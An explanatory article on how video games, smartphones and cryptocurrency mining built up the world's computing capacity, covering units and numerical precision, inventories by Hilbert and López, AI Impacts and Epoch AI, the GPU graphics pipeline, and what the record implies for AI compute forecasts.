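# How gaming hardware, smartphones and cryptocurrency mining expanded the world's computing capacity, and what that means for forecasting AI compute

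## What is computing capacity, and when is there too much of it?

Computing capacity is the amount of calculation that a machine, or a group of machines, can do in a given time. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) call it "compute" and watch it closely because larger AI models and more users need more of it. AI companies became large buyers of chips only recently. Before that, most of the money behind the growth in the world's computing capacity came from people buying games machines and phones and, for some years, equipment for mining cryptocurrency.

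That history raises three questions. How much computing power did consumer demand add to the world? Did it shape the hardware AI runs on? And what does the record imply for forecasts of AI compute, including the worry about a "hardware overhang", in which the hardware for powerful AI already exists when someone develops the software? Whether the consumer build-up was overproduction, meaning more computing power than anyone needed, depends on what "capacity" and "too much" mean, and each can mean several things.

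### Three kinds of processor

A processor is a chip that follows instructions. It fetches numbers from memory, then adds, multiplies or compares them, and stores the result before moving on to the next instruction.

A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose processor. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips, a CPU runs a single sequence of operations as fast as possible and can handle a few tens of sequences at once. It suits tasks like recalculating a household budget in a spreadsheet, where each total depends on the one before. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of sequences at once, each more slowly, but does far more work in total. GPUs are commonly used to draw video games. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, the picture changes perhaps 60 times a second, and the GPU can work out the colour of each pixel without waiting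 for the others.

Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, happen to need the same kind of work. They multiply large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* puts a GPU's advantage over a CPU at about tenfold on a typical training job.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one task. It is less flexible than a programmable chip, but it does that task faster and with less electricity. The chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine is an ASIC that repeats one kind of guess. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an ASIC for a broader task, the arithmetic of neural networks.

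Sources use the term "application-specific" loosely. Google's *Ask a Techspert* calls the GPU a type of ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Hilbert and López's *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012) classes GPUs as "application-specific" computers, along with the controllers in microwave ovens. Its "general-purpose" totals therefore exclude graphics chips, although it counts games consoles as general-purpose.

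### Units, and why the same chip has many speeds

The usual measure of speed today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a decimal number that a computer stores as some digits and an exponent, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

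Older inventories use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Hilbert and López, who counted the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007, chose MIPS because the records of the 1980s and 1990s used it. They acknowledge that it overstates the performance of some processor designs and understates that of others, and they had to convert from FLOP/s for graphics chips. No fixed conversion exists between the two units, because an instruction can be a comparison or a jump as well as a sum. A long series that joins them can therefore show orders of magnitude but not finer differences. Both units also leave out improvements in software. A 1 MIPS machine could do more in 2007 than in 1986 because programmers had found better methods.

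FLOP/s has a trap of its own, which is precision: how many bits (binary digits) the chip spends on each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, enough for simulating the weather. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and yet much of the arithmetic in a neural network tolerates that coarseness. NVIDIA publishes these peak speeds for one current AI chip, the Rubin GPU:

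| Size of each number | Peak speed, teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 4 bits, skipping zeros | 50,000 |
| 4 bits | 35,000 |
| 8 bits | 17,500 |
| 16 bits | 4,000 |
| 32 bits | 130 |
| 64 bits | 33 |

The top figure is about 1,500 times the bottom one for the same chip. Low-precision numbers need smaller circuits, so more of those circuits fit on a chip. The designers also devoted much of the chip to units that multiply whole grids of low-precision numbers at once.

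Comparisons that ignore this can be badly misleading. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips at 2,000 exaFLOP/s, but in 64-bit arithmetic the same site would peak at about 1.3 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, achieves more than that in practice. TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists it at 1.8 exaFLOP/s on the standard 64-bit test. El Capitan's speed also depends on the test. It reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s on one that allows lower precision and 0.017 exaFLOP/s on one that imitates data-heavy scientific work.

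Analysts often express the combined computing power of different makes of AI chip in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it. This figure also depends on the numerical precision they assume.

### Training, running and the limits on the peak

AI companies use chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by passing a huge amount of text or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's request.

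Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training takes about six operations per parameter per token, excluding a term that grows with the length of the text. Two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) produce the prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Running the trained model takes only the first two.

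Beam, a language model that the AI company Reflection released in 2026, uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training run, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is six times the product of those numbers. Generating about 71 trillion tokens would take the same amount, so for a popular model, inference can use more computation than training. Experiments are also a large use of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments.

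Training and inference strain the hardware differently, and neither gets near the peak figure. Inference usually runs short of memory speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters from memory, where Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, note that it uses each of them only once before the next step. They apply a rule known as the roofline model:

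attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak speed, B is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can fetch per second) and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte. The Rubin GPU fetches 19.2 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, I is 2 and the chip runs at 38.4 teraFLOP/s. Its 8-bit peak is 17,500 teraFLOP/s, so a chip serving a single user this way would run at about 0.2% of its rated speed.

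Operators partly solve this problem by serving hundreds of users together, so that each parameter the chip fetches is used for all of them. The benefit is limited because each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must read again for each new token and cannot use for other users' requests.

In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The growth in FLOP/s therefore overstates how much more useful the chips became for any task that depends on memory bandwidth.

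Training reuses each parameter across many tokens at once, so memory speed matters less. But it spreads one job over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and the links between them are much slower than each chip's own memory. A Rubin GPU reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, but exchanges data with other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes per second and with the wider network at 0.45. These slow links help keep chips below their peak speed. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs of the previous generation, and when training was going well, they did useful arithmetic at 21% of their 16-bit peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, so Beam may be on the low side. Slow warm-ups after 103 restarts brought the average down to 18%.

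### Installed and effective capacity

Installed capacity is what all existing devices could compute per second if they all ran at full speed. To estimate it, one multiplies the number of devices of each type by the speed of one such device and adds up the results. Effective capacity is the part of installed capacity in use, averaged over time.

The amount of capacity "in use" depends on how use is measured, as Hilbert and López show with an example about internet connections. Four households pay for lines of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, so the installed capacity is 10 megabits per second. Weighting each line by the hours its owner reports being online gives an average of 0.5. Measuring the data that actually flows gives 0.3, because people spend much of their time online reading pages that have already loaded.

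The same gap exists in computing. Reflection's cluster spent 77% of its 21.9 days on work that ended up in the finished model, Beam. The chips averaged 18% of their top speed during that work, so only about 14% of the arithmetic they could in theory have done went into Beam. This was an expensive machine with engineers watching over it, so 100% is an unreasonable standard for a home computer.

Hilbert and López could estimate the effective capacity of the world's computers only from hours of use, a cruder measure. Their estimate for general-purpose computers was 6–9% of installed capacity. The true share must be lower, because a computer rarely works at full speed even while someone is using it.

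### Three meanings of overproduction

A low figure like this is the usual evidence that the world has built too many computers. It is evidence of one kind of excess, idle capacity, which means devices that people own but leave unused most of the time. Suppose a phone can perform a trillion operations per second and its owner uses it for one hour a day. Averaged over the day, it performs at most 42 billion operations per second, or 4% of its capacity. If the processor runs at a quarter of its speed during that hour, the average is 1%.

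Personally owned devices normally have idle capacity because their owners don't share them. A phone's owner has to buy a processor fast enough for the most demanding second of the day. Subscribers to a telephone network share its capacity and seldom all call at once, so the network can be much smaller than the sum of their connections.

A glut, by contrast, is a supply of goods that the maker cannot sell at the planned price. Suppose a company builds 100,000 graphics cards at a cost of $350 each and plans to charge $500. It sells 60,000 at that price but has to cut the price to $300 to sell the other 40,000, losing $2 million on them. Prices and unsold stock are the evidence of a glut, regardless of how many hours a day the buyers play games.

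The third meaning, reusable surplus, is capacity built for one purpose that can later serve another. Suppose a mining firm closes with 1,000 graphics cards and 1,000 mining ASICs. If 800 of the cards have enough memory to render films or run small AI models, the reusable surplus is 800 of the 2,000 devices. The ASICs are all scrap, however fast they were. They would not count toward a total in FLOP/s either, because the mining they do involves no floating-point arithmetic.

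These conditions can occur separately. A phone that lies idle for 23 hours a day does not indicate a glut if its owner paid full price and would do so again. An unsold graphics card is part of a glut, but it may work well for AI. A mining ASIC may sell for more than its list price and run day and night at the height of a boom, yet be of no use to anyone else when the boom ends. Hours of use therefore cannot show whether manufacturers misjudged their market, and a crash in graphics card prices does not necessarily mean that AI developers gained any hardware.

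## How much computing power has the world had, and in which devices?

The fullest count of the world's computers covers 1986 to 2007. Later estimates either build on it or use much rougher methods.

Hilbert and López estimated installed capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each type by their performance. Their study, which also covered storage and communication, drew on more than 1,100 sources. About 300 of these dealt with computing, including the TOP500 list for supercomputers and published speed tests for personal computers (PCs).

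Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. General-purpose computers let the user decide what to compute. They include PCs, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do one job inside another device. Hilbert and López counted three kinds of these: GPUs, microcontrollers (the small chips that run cars and microwave ovens) and digital signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals in modems and CD players. They wanted to show that the application-specific group had more capacity than the general-purpose one and that its lead was growing, and three kinds were enough for that. Their world total is too low in this respect, because it leaves out many other embedded chips.

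| Year | World capacity, instructions per second | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 730 tera (7.3 × 10¹⁴) | |
| 1993 | 22.5 peta (2.25 × 10¹⁶) | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 exa (1.8 × 10¹⁸) | 87% |
| 2007 | 196 exa (1.96 × 10²⁰) | 95% |

The world's computing capacity rose about 270,000-fold in 21 years, growing 81% a year and doubling every 14 months. General-purpose capacity grew 61% a year and application-specific capacity 86%. The world economy grew about 6% a year over the same period.

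The first version of the inventory, published in 2011, had lower growth rates of 58% and 83% a year. Vipul Naik used these rates in 2014 in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Hilbert and López updated their data for the 2012 version and described the effect on the 2007 figures as slight. The general-purpose total for 2007 hardly changed, from 6.4 exa-instructions per second in the first version to about 6 exa (3% of 196 exa) in the second. But a difference of three percentage points a year compounds to 40–50% over 21 years, so lower figures for 1986 or a different way of averaging probably explain most of the revision.

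### Which devices held the capacity

In 2007 PCs had 66% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity and games consoles had 25%. The first iPhone went on sale that year, and phones and organisers had 6%. Servers and mainframes had 3%, supercomputers 0.3% and pocket calculators 0.03%. Consoles therefore had about eight times the capacity of all servers and mainframes, and about 80 times that of all supercomputers.

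Naik's notes swap the last two shares, giving supercomputers 0.03%, which cannot be right. Hilbert and López also estimated that supercomputers did 4% of the general-purpose computing that took place, because they run for many more hours than a PC. If the average machine was in use 6% of the time, a machine that ran constantly would have a share of the computing done at most about 17 times its share of capacity. A 0.03% share of capacity would therefore give supercomputers at most 0.5% of the computing done, while a 0.3% share could give them up to 5%, which is consistent with the 4% estimate.

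General-purpose computers provided 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3% in 2007. Microcontrollers provided most of the capacity until the mid-1990s. GPUs, the chips that render images on screens, then overtook them and came to provide most of the total.

Hilbert and López's GPU total includes the graphics circuits built into ordinary PCs, such as office computers, as well as separate graphics cards, so gamers did not necessarily pay for most of the world's computing power. By their definition, an application-specific chip does one job, so this capacity was not free for other uses. The world total is also less reliable than the figure of 6 exa-instructions per second for general-purpose machines. Application-specific devices made up 97% of the total in 2007, so any error in converting GPU speeds from FLOP/s to instructions would carry over to it almost in full.

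### More devices or better ones

Capacity can grow because people own more devices or because each device is faster. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more …*, separated the two with a simple identity:

growth in capacity = growth in the number of devices × growth in average performance

From 1986 to 2007, the number of general-purpose computers grew 8% a year and their average performance grew 49% a year. Together, these increased their total computing capacity by 61% a year (1.08 × 1.49 = 1.61, where each number is the ratio of one year's value to the previous year's).

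| Average growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| General-purpose: average performance | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| General-purpose: capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Application-specific: average performance | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
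| Application-specific: capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |

Over the whole period, the world acquired about five times as many general-purpose computers, and the average one became more than 4,000 times faster. For application-specific chips the factors were about 16 and nearly 30,000. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide up a product, better devices account for roughly five-sixths of the growth in general-purpose capacity and four-fifths in the other group. (Hilbert's text at one point calls the 61% and 86% growth in the number of computers. They are the growth in capacity.)

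Hilbert attributes the speed-up in the application-specific group mainly to graphics chips. Part of it may reflect a change in the mix of chips, because the group's average speed rises when fast chips become a larger share of it, even if no type of chip improves.

A household that replaces its PC every four years adds nothing to the count of devices, but each purchase may multiply its computing capacity several times. Replacement sales could therefore make capacity grow far faster than the number of owners. Capacity could also keep growing quickly after nearly everyone who wanted a device had one, provided that chips kept getting faster for the same price.

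### The extrapolation that failed

A forecaster could estimate the 2014 total by starting from 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007 and applying the 86% annual growth rate of application-specific chips, since they made up nearly all of the 2007 total. Seven years at 86% is a 77-fold increase, which gives about 1.5 × 10²² instructions per second.

This number is too high to be plausible, given what the hardware would cost. AI Impacts (2016), a group that researches questions about the future of AI, treated an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation. It used the price of GPUs, the cheapest hardware it knew of, which was about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion operations per second). If a GPU lasts three years, each gigaFLOP/s costs about $1 a year. The extrapolated stock of 1.5 × 10¹³ gigaFLOP/s would therefore cost about $15 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of world output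 at the time (about $80 trillion).

Naik's notes also contained an even higher range for the capacity of all the world's computers in 2014, 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10²² to 10²⁴). At AI Impacts' prices, that capacity would have cost between 13% and 1,300% of world output. Katja Grace (2016), who wrote up the puzzle for AI Impacts, got a similarly absurd result another way. She tripled Naik's range to update it to 2016 and found that computing hardware would be worth between 40% and 4,000% of all the wealth in the world.

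Naik's range was too high because he misread his starting figure and assumed unbroken growth. He took the 2011 figure of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second to be the computing that general-purpose machines actually did, when it was their installed capacity. He then multiplied his estimate of the computing done worldwide in 2014, 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOP/s, by 100 to allow for idle machines, although the starting figure already included idle capacity. Without that multiplication, dividing 6.4 × 10¹⁸ by 3% gives about 2 × 10²⁰ for all types of computer in 2007, and seven years of growth at 83% a year brings this to about 1.5 × 10²², near the bottom of his final range. The misreading therefore explains the top of the range, and the assumption of unbroken growth explains why even the bottom was too high. Naik saw a problem with the upper figures, remarking that running every computer at full capacity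 would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

AI Impacts replaced the extrapolation with an estimate from spending. Hilbert and López had described this as the main alternative to counting devices, and other researchers had used it for company servers. The steps were as follows:

1. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computer hardware in 2015. The sources disagreed that widely.
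2. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that money would buy 1 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. With three years' purchases still in use, the stock would be 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹.
4. Spending had been rising and much hardware is not the cheapest available, so the true figure was probably lower, though by less than a factor of four. This moved the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.
5. That is below Hilbert and López's total for 2007, and the stock is unlikely to have shrunk. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom to 2 × 10²⁰.

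The estimate for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, costing 0.3% to 1.9% of world output a year. Grace also checked the 2007 total against world output. At about $5 per billion instructions per second, the hardware would have been worth $1 trillion, or 1.5% of world output, which is plausible.

If the new estimate was right, the world's computing capacity had grown by no more than 25% a year since 2007, after two decades of growth at about 80% a year. AI Impacts was surprised and suggested that hardware prices were falling more slowly, or that buyers had lost interest in more computing power. It also said Hilbert and López might have overestimated the 2007 stock, in which case the real slowdown was smaller.

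There is a further possibility, which is that $3 was too high a price. Going from $5 in 2007 to $3 in 2015 would be a very slow decline for computer hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists NVIDIA's P100, a GPU for data centres, at $5,700 on its release in 2016. The P100's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic was about 10 teraFLOP/s, so each gigaFLOP/s cost less than 60 cents. At that price the same spending would buy five times as much, and AI Impacts' range could be several times too low. In the other direction, the method assumes that everyone bought the cheapest computing power on the market, although much of what people pay for a laptop goes on its screen, battery and memory. These errors partly cancel, but the true uncertainty is wider than the published range. (AI Impacts has since put a notice on the page saying that it is out of date and may have been wrong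 even for 2015.)

The argument against the extrapolation still holds at the lower price of 57 cents per gigaFLOP/s, because 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s would have cost about $3 trillion a year. That is twice the highest estimate of the world's annual spending on all hardware.

An error of this size could badly distort a forecast of AI. AI Impacts compared the world's hardware with the human brain, using 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, the median of the estimates it had collected. On that figure, the computers of 2015 could have run the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 brains, while Naik's range implies 10,000 to a million. The comparison is very loose, since the brain estimates run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but anyone worried about a hardware overhang would draw different conclusions from the two results.

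### The count since 2015

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated this capacity at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹.

AI Impacts again based its estimate on spending. For each year, it multiplied consultants' estimates of the size of the GPU market by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, then subtracted the GPUs that had probably failed. For its central estimate, it assumed that GPUs last six years on average. For its low estimate, it used three years, based on a study of GPUs in a supercomputer, and for its high estimate, it assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still worked. Google's TPUs added less than 1% to the total.

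AI Impacts added 32-bit speeds for GPUs to 16-bit speeds for TPUs, which makes little difference because there are so few TPUs. A larger uncertainty is which GPUs the total includes, because the consultants' reports are behind paywalls. A sample from one report covered graphics circuits inside other chips, including Apple's, so the estimate probably includes some phones and ordinary laptops as well as gaming cards and data-centre chips.

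This total is about 20 times the 2007 figure, which implies growth of roughly 22% a year over 15 years. That rate is only approximate because the two totals cover different devices in different units, but it supports AI Impacts' earlier finding that growth slowed sharply after 2007.

AI still used only a small share of this hardware. Google trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, over 64 days. AI Impacts calculated that the training took about 0.01% of the computation the world's GPUs and TPUs could have done in that time.

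Dedicated AI chips have multiplied since then. The most detailed count of them is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips together provide the large majority of AI capacity. Few of these companies publish sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices, analysts' reports and company statements. It is most confident about NVIDIA and least confident about Amazon. For most chips, the top of its 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

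Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total covers all chips that their makers have delivered, including any that are not yet installed in a data centre or have gone out of service.

Ignoring retirements would seriously distort a count of PCs, but it matters less for AI chips because nearly all of their capacity is new. Epoch AI's quarterly table omits chips sold before 2022. Its central estimates add up to 0.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2023 and 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. Chips delivered in the first nine months of 2025 account for 58% of the later total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published with the data in January 2026, gives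 the total as more than 15 million. NVIDIA chips provide about two-thirds of the capacity.

The table adds up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies about 33 million by mid-2026. A second calculation gives the same figure. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025, which would take it from 6.9 million to about 21 million by the end of that year, and another half-year of growth at Li's rate brings it to 33 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than all five chip designers together delivered in the last quarter of 2024.

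### Phones, gaming GPUs and AI chips compared

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so 33 million H100-equivalents come to about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is 16 times AI Impacts' total for every GPU and TPU in early 2023. The H100-equivalent total uses 8-bit arithmetic and AI Impacts' total mostly 32-bit, so the comparison doesn't show that AI chips now have far more computing power than all other devices.

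A fair comparison needs the same numerical precision for every device. The table below gives rough estimates for mid-2026. The number of AI chips and their 8-bit speed come from Epoch AI's data. The other inputs are round-number assumptions, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. "Gaming GPUs" means the graphics chips in gaming PCs and recent consoles. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

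| | Number in use | 32-bit speed of each | 32-bit total per second | 8-bit speed of each | 8-bit total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 5 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Gaming GPUs | 300 million | 10 | 3 × 10²¹ | 50 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| AI chips (H100-equivalents) | 33 million | 40 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1,979 | 6.5 × 10²² |

AI chips rank last in 32-bit arithmetic, with about a fifth of the combined total, but first in 8-bit arithmetic, with about three-fifths.

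This is because AI chips gain far more speed from low precision than gaming GPUs do. A gaming GPU renders images mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, so it needs many 32-bit circuits, and under the assumptions above it runs only five times as fast at 8 bits as at 32. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU runs about 135 times as fast. The gap is smaller for older AI chips, so the table assumes a ratio of 50 for the whole stock.

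The order of phones and gaming GPUs is uncertain, since a small change in the assumed speed of the average phone would reverse it. It is also uncertain whether AI chips belong in last place at 32 bits. If their ratio were 30 instead of 50, their total would rise to 2.2 × 10²¹, and the difference from phones would be well within the margin of error.

Their first place at 8 bits is more certain. For phones to match them, the average phone would need to perform 13 trillion operations per second. Expensive recent phones have AI circuits that exceed this, but most phones in use are older or cheaper. For gaming GPUs to match them, the average GPU would need to reach about 220 trillion, more than four times the assumed speed.

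The table omits tablets, televisions, cars, the main processors of PCs and servers, and basic graphics in office computers. Including them would raise the consumer totals at both precisions, but mostly at 32 bits. The three 32-bit totals add up to 6.8 × 10²¹, which is plausible given AI Impacts' estimate of 4 × 10²¹ for early 2023.

The 8-bit column is the relevant one for AI, because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. By that measure, AI chips have only recently overtaken consumer devices. In mid-2025, AI chips totaled 12.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 × 10²² operations per second, the same as the table's figure for the world's phones.

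## How did video games drive the growth of graphics chips?

Graphics chips came to provide most of the world's computing capacity because games could use almost any amount of arithmetic, and tens of millions of people bought slightly faster chips every few years.

### From a scene to a picture

A game stores a 3D scene as a mesh of triangles. Each corner of a triangle, or vertex, has a position in space and some further data, such as which part of an image to paint there. To turn the mesh into a picture, the GPU goes through a fixed sequence of steps that engineers call the graphics pipeline:

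1. **Vertices.** The GPU multiplies each vertex's position by a 4 × 4 grid of numbers that describes where the object and the camera are. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. It then divides the result by the distance from the camera, so that an object ten times as far away looks a tenth of the size.
2. **Rasterisation.** The GPU works out which pixels each triangle covers. For an edge running from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁), it calculates (x − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) − (y − y₀)(x₁ − x₀) for the pixel at (x, y). The answer is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. A pixel lies inside the triangle if all three edges give the same sign.
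3. **Shading.** The GPU calculates a colour for each covered pixel. The simplest method looks up the surface's colour in a stored image, called a texture, and multiplies it by a brightness that depends on the angle between the surface and the light.
4. **Depth test.** Several triangles may cover the same pixel. The GPU keeps a record of the nearest one so far and discards anything behind it.

The steps run in order, but almost all the work within a step can be done in parallel. The position of one vertex on the screen does not depend on any other vertex, and a pixel's colour does not depend on its neighbour's. Blurs and some reflections do need neighbouring pixels, so games add them in a separate pass after drawing the basic picture. Neighbouring pixels also tend to need the same instructions applied to different numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore issue each instruction to a group of 32 pixels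 or vertices at once, which leaves more of the chip free for arithmetic.

The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate:

operations per second = pixels per frame × frames per second × operations per pixel

| | Late 1990s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 640 × 480 | 3,840 × 2,160 |
| Pixels per frame | 307,200 | 8,294,400 |
| Frames per second | 30 | 60 |
| Operations per pixel (assumed) | 100 | 10,000 |
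| Operations per second | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion |

A home PC's CPU in 1997 ran at 200 to 300 million cycles per second and did about one floating-point operation per cycle, so it was too slow for even the smaller job. Games that ran without a graphics card had to do far less computation for each pixel.

The total rises 5,400-fold between the two columns. Resolution accounts for a factor of 27, frame rate for a factor of 2 and work per pixel for a factor of 100, which is an assumption. Demand did not level off when screens became sharp enough because developers can always do more computation for each pixel, for instance by following rays of light as they bounce around a room.

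### From fixed functions to programmable processors

The first popular 3D cards, such as 3dfx's Voodoo of 1996, handled rasterisation, textures and the depth test. The CPU still had to position and light every vertex, which limited how many triangles a scene could have.

NVIDIA's GeForce 256, released in October 1999, moved that work onto the graphics chip. NVIDIA marketed it as the world's first GPU, which it defined as a single chip that did all these jobs and could process at least 10 million polygons per second. Developers wanted rounder characters and larger landscapes, and wanted the CPU free for physics and computer-controlled opponents. But the chip's functions were fixed. A developer could set the colour of a light or the shininess of a surface but not change the formula that combined them, so games tended to look alike.

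The GeForce 3 of 2001 let developers write their own formulas in short programs called shaders. A vertex shader could have up to 128 instructions and could bend a character's skin around its joints or make grass sway. A pixel shader could have only about a dozen, enough for rippling water or a bumpy wall. Pixel shaders also used coarse fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors built up over a long calculation into visible bands of colour. In 2002 NVIDIA's rival ATI released the Radeon 9700, whose pixel shaders used floating-point numbers and could run longer programs. Games could now handle a bright sky and a dark doorway in the same picture. Game developers had asked for floating-point arithmetic to improve lighting, but scientists need it too.

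These chips still had separate processors for vertices and pixels. NVIDIA's GeForce 7900 GTX, released in early 2006, had 8 vertex processors and 24 pixel processors. Most of the pixel processors were idle while a game drew a dense mesh that covered few pixels, and the vertex processors were idle while it drew a large flat wall. Developers had to design scenes around the chipmaker's ratio of vertex to pixel processors.

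ATI's chip for the Xbox 360 removed the division between vertex and pixel processors in 2005, and NVIDIA followed in November 2006 with the GeForce 8800 GTX. Its 128 identical processors could work on vertices or pixels as the scene required. Each processor had to be fairly general to run every kind of shader, and NVIDIA used its CUDA software to open them to programs unrelated to graphics.

Since 2018 NVIDIA's gaming cards have also had circuits for tracing rays of light and for running small neural networks. The networks fill in pixels, and sometimes whole frames, that the GPU has not rendered in the usual way. NVIDIA (2023) counted more than 50 games and applications that supported DLSS 3, a version of this technique, or would soon. A game that renders at 1,920 × 1,080 and uses a network to fill in the rest of a 3,840 × 2,160 screen shades only a quarter of the pixels, so the formula above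 now overstates the work for many games.

### Who paid for the designs

From the GeForce 256 in 1999 to the GeForce 8 series in 2006, NVIDIA released a new generation about once a year. Developers wrote games with adjustable settings, and the highest settings often needed hardware that few people owned yet. *Crysis*, released in 2007, ran poorly at its highest settings even on an 8800 GTX. Players who wanted those settings bought a new card, and developers designed their next games for the better hardware. The pace has since slowed to about one generation every two years.

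Large sales made this affordable. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or ten million. A $500 million design would add $25 to the cost of each card if the company sold 20 million to gamers, but $5,000 if it sold 100,000 to scientists. A manufacturer can also sell imperfect chips to players with less to spend. The cheaper GeForce 8800 GTS used the same chip as the GTX, but with only 96 of its 128 processors switched on.

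The PC market for graphics chips is still large. *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter*, by the analyst Peddie, reports that manufacturers shipped 66.8 million PC CPUs in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.16 GPUs for each, or about 77 million GPUs. (The release gives the total as 756 million, which looks like 75.6 million without its decimal point.) Most of these GPUs are basic graphics circuits that come with the CPU. Peddie expects one in four PCs to have a separate graphics chip over the next five years, which would be about 17 million chips per quarter at the same rate of sales.

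NVIDIA relied heavily on gaming to fund its chip designs. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* reports that the company spent $2.13 billion on research, sales and administration in the year ending January 2017. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 58.8%. If every part of the business had that margin, gaming earned $2.39 billion in gross profit, enough to cover all of those expenses, while data centres earned $0.49 billion, less than a quarter of them. Data-centre chips probably had a higher margin than gaming cards, but even their entire revenue of $830 million would have covered only 39% of the expenses, so NVIDIA could not have supported its research at that time on data-centre sales alone.

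### Consoles and the PlayStation 3

Console makers also put expensive chips into homes by selling consoles near or below cost. They made the money back on games, since outside publishers must pay them a fee for each copy sold.

Sony's PlayStation 3 was an extreme example of a console sold at a loss. It went on sale in November 2006 with a new processor called Cell, a GPU that NVIDIA had adapted from its GeForce 7 series, and a Blu-ray drive. The version with a 60-gigabyte disk sold for $599 in the United States. The research firm iSuppli took one apart and estimated that the parts and assembly cost $840, not counting the controller, cables and packaging. By that estimate, Sony lost at least $241 on each one, and more after the retailer's share. It lost at least $307 on the cheaper version, which sold for $499. Sony's games division made an operating loss of ¥232 billion (about $2 billion)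 in the year to March 2007, which Sony said was mainly because it sold the console for less than it cost to make.

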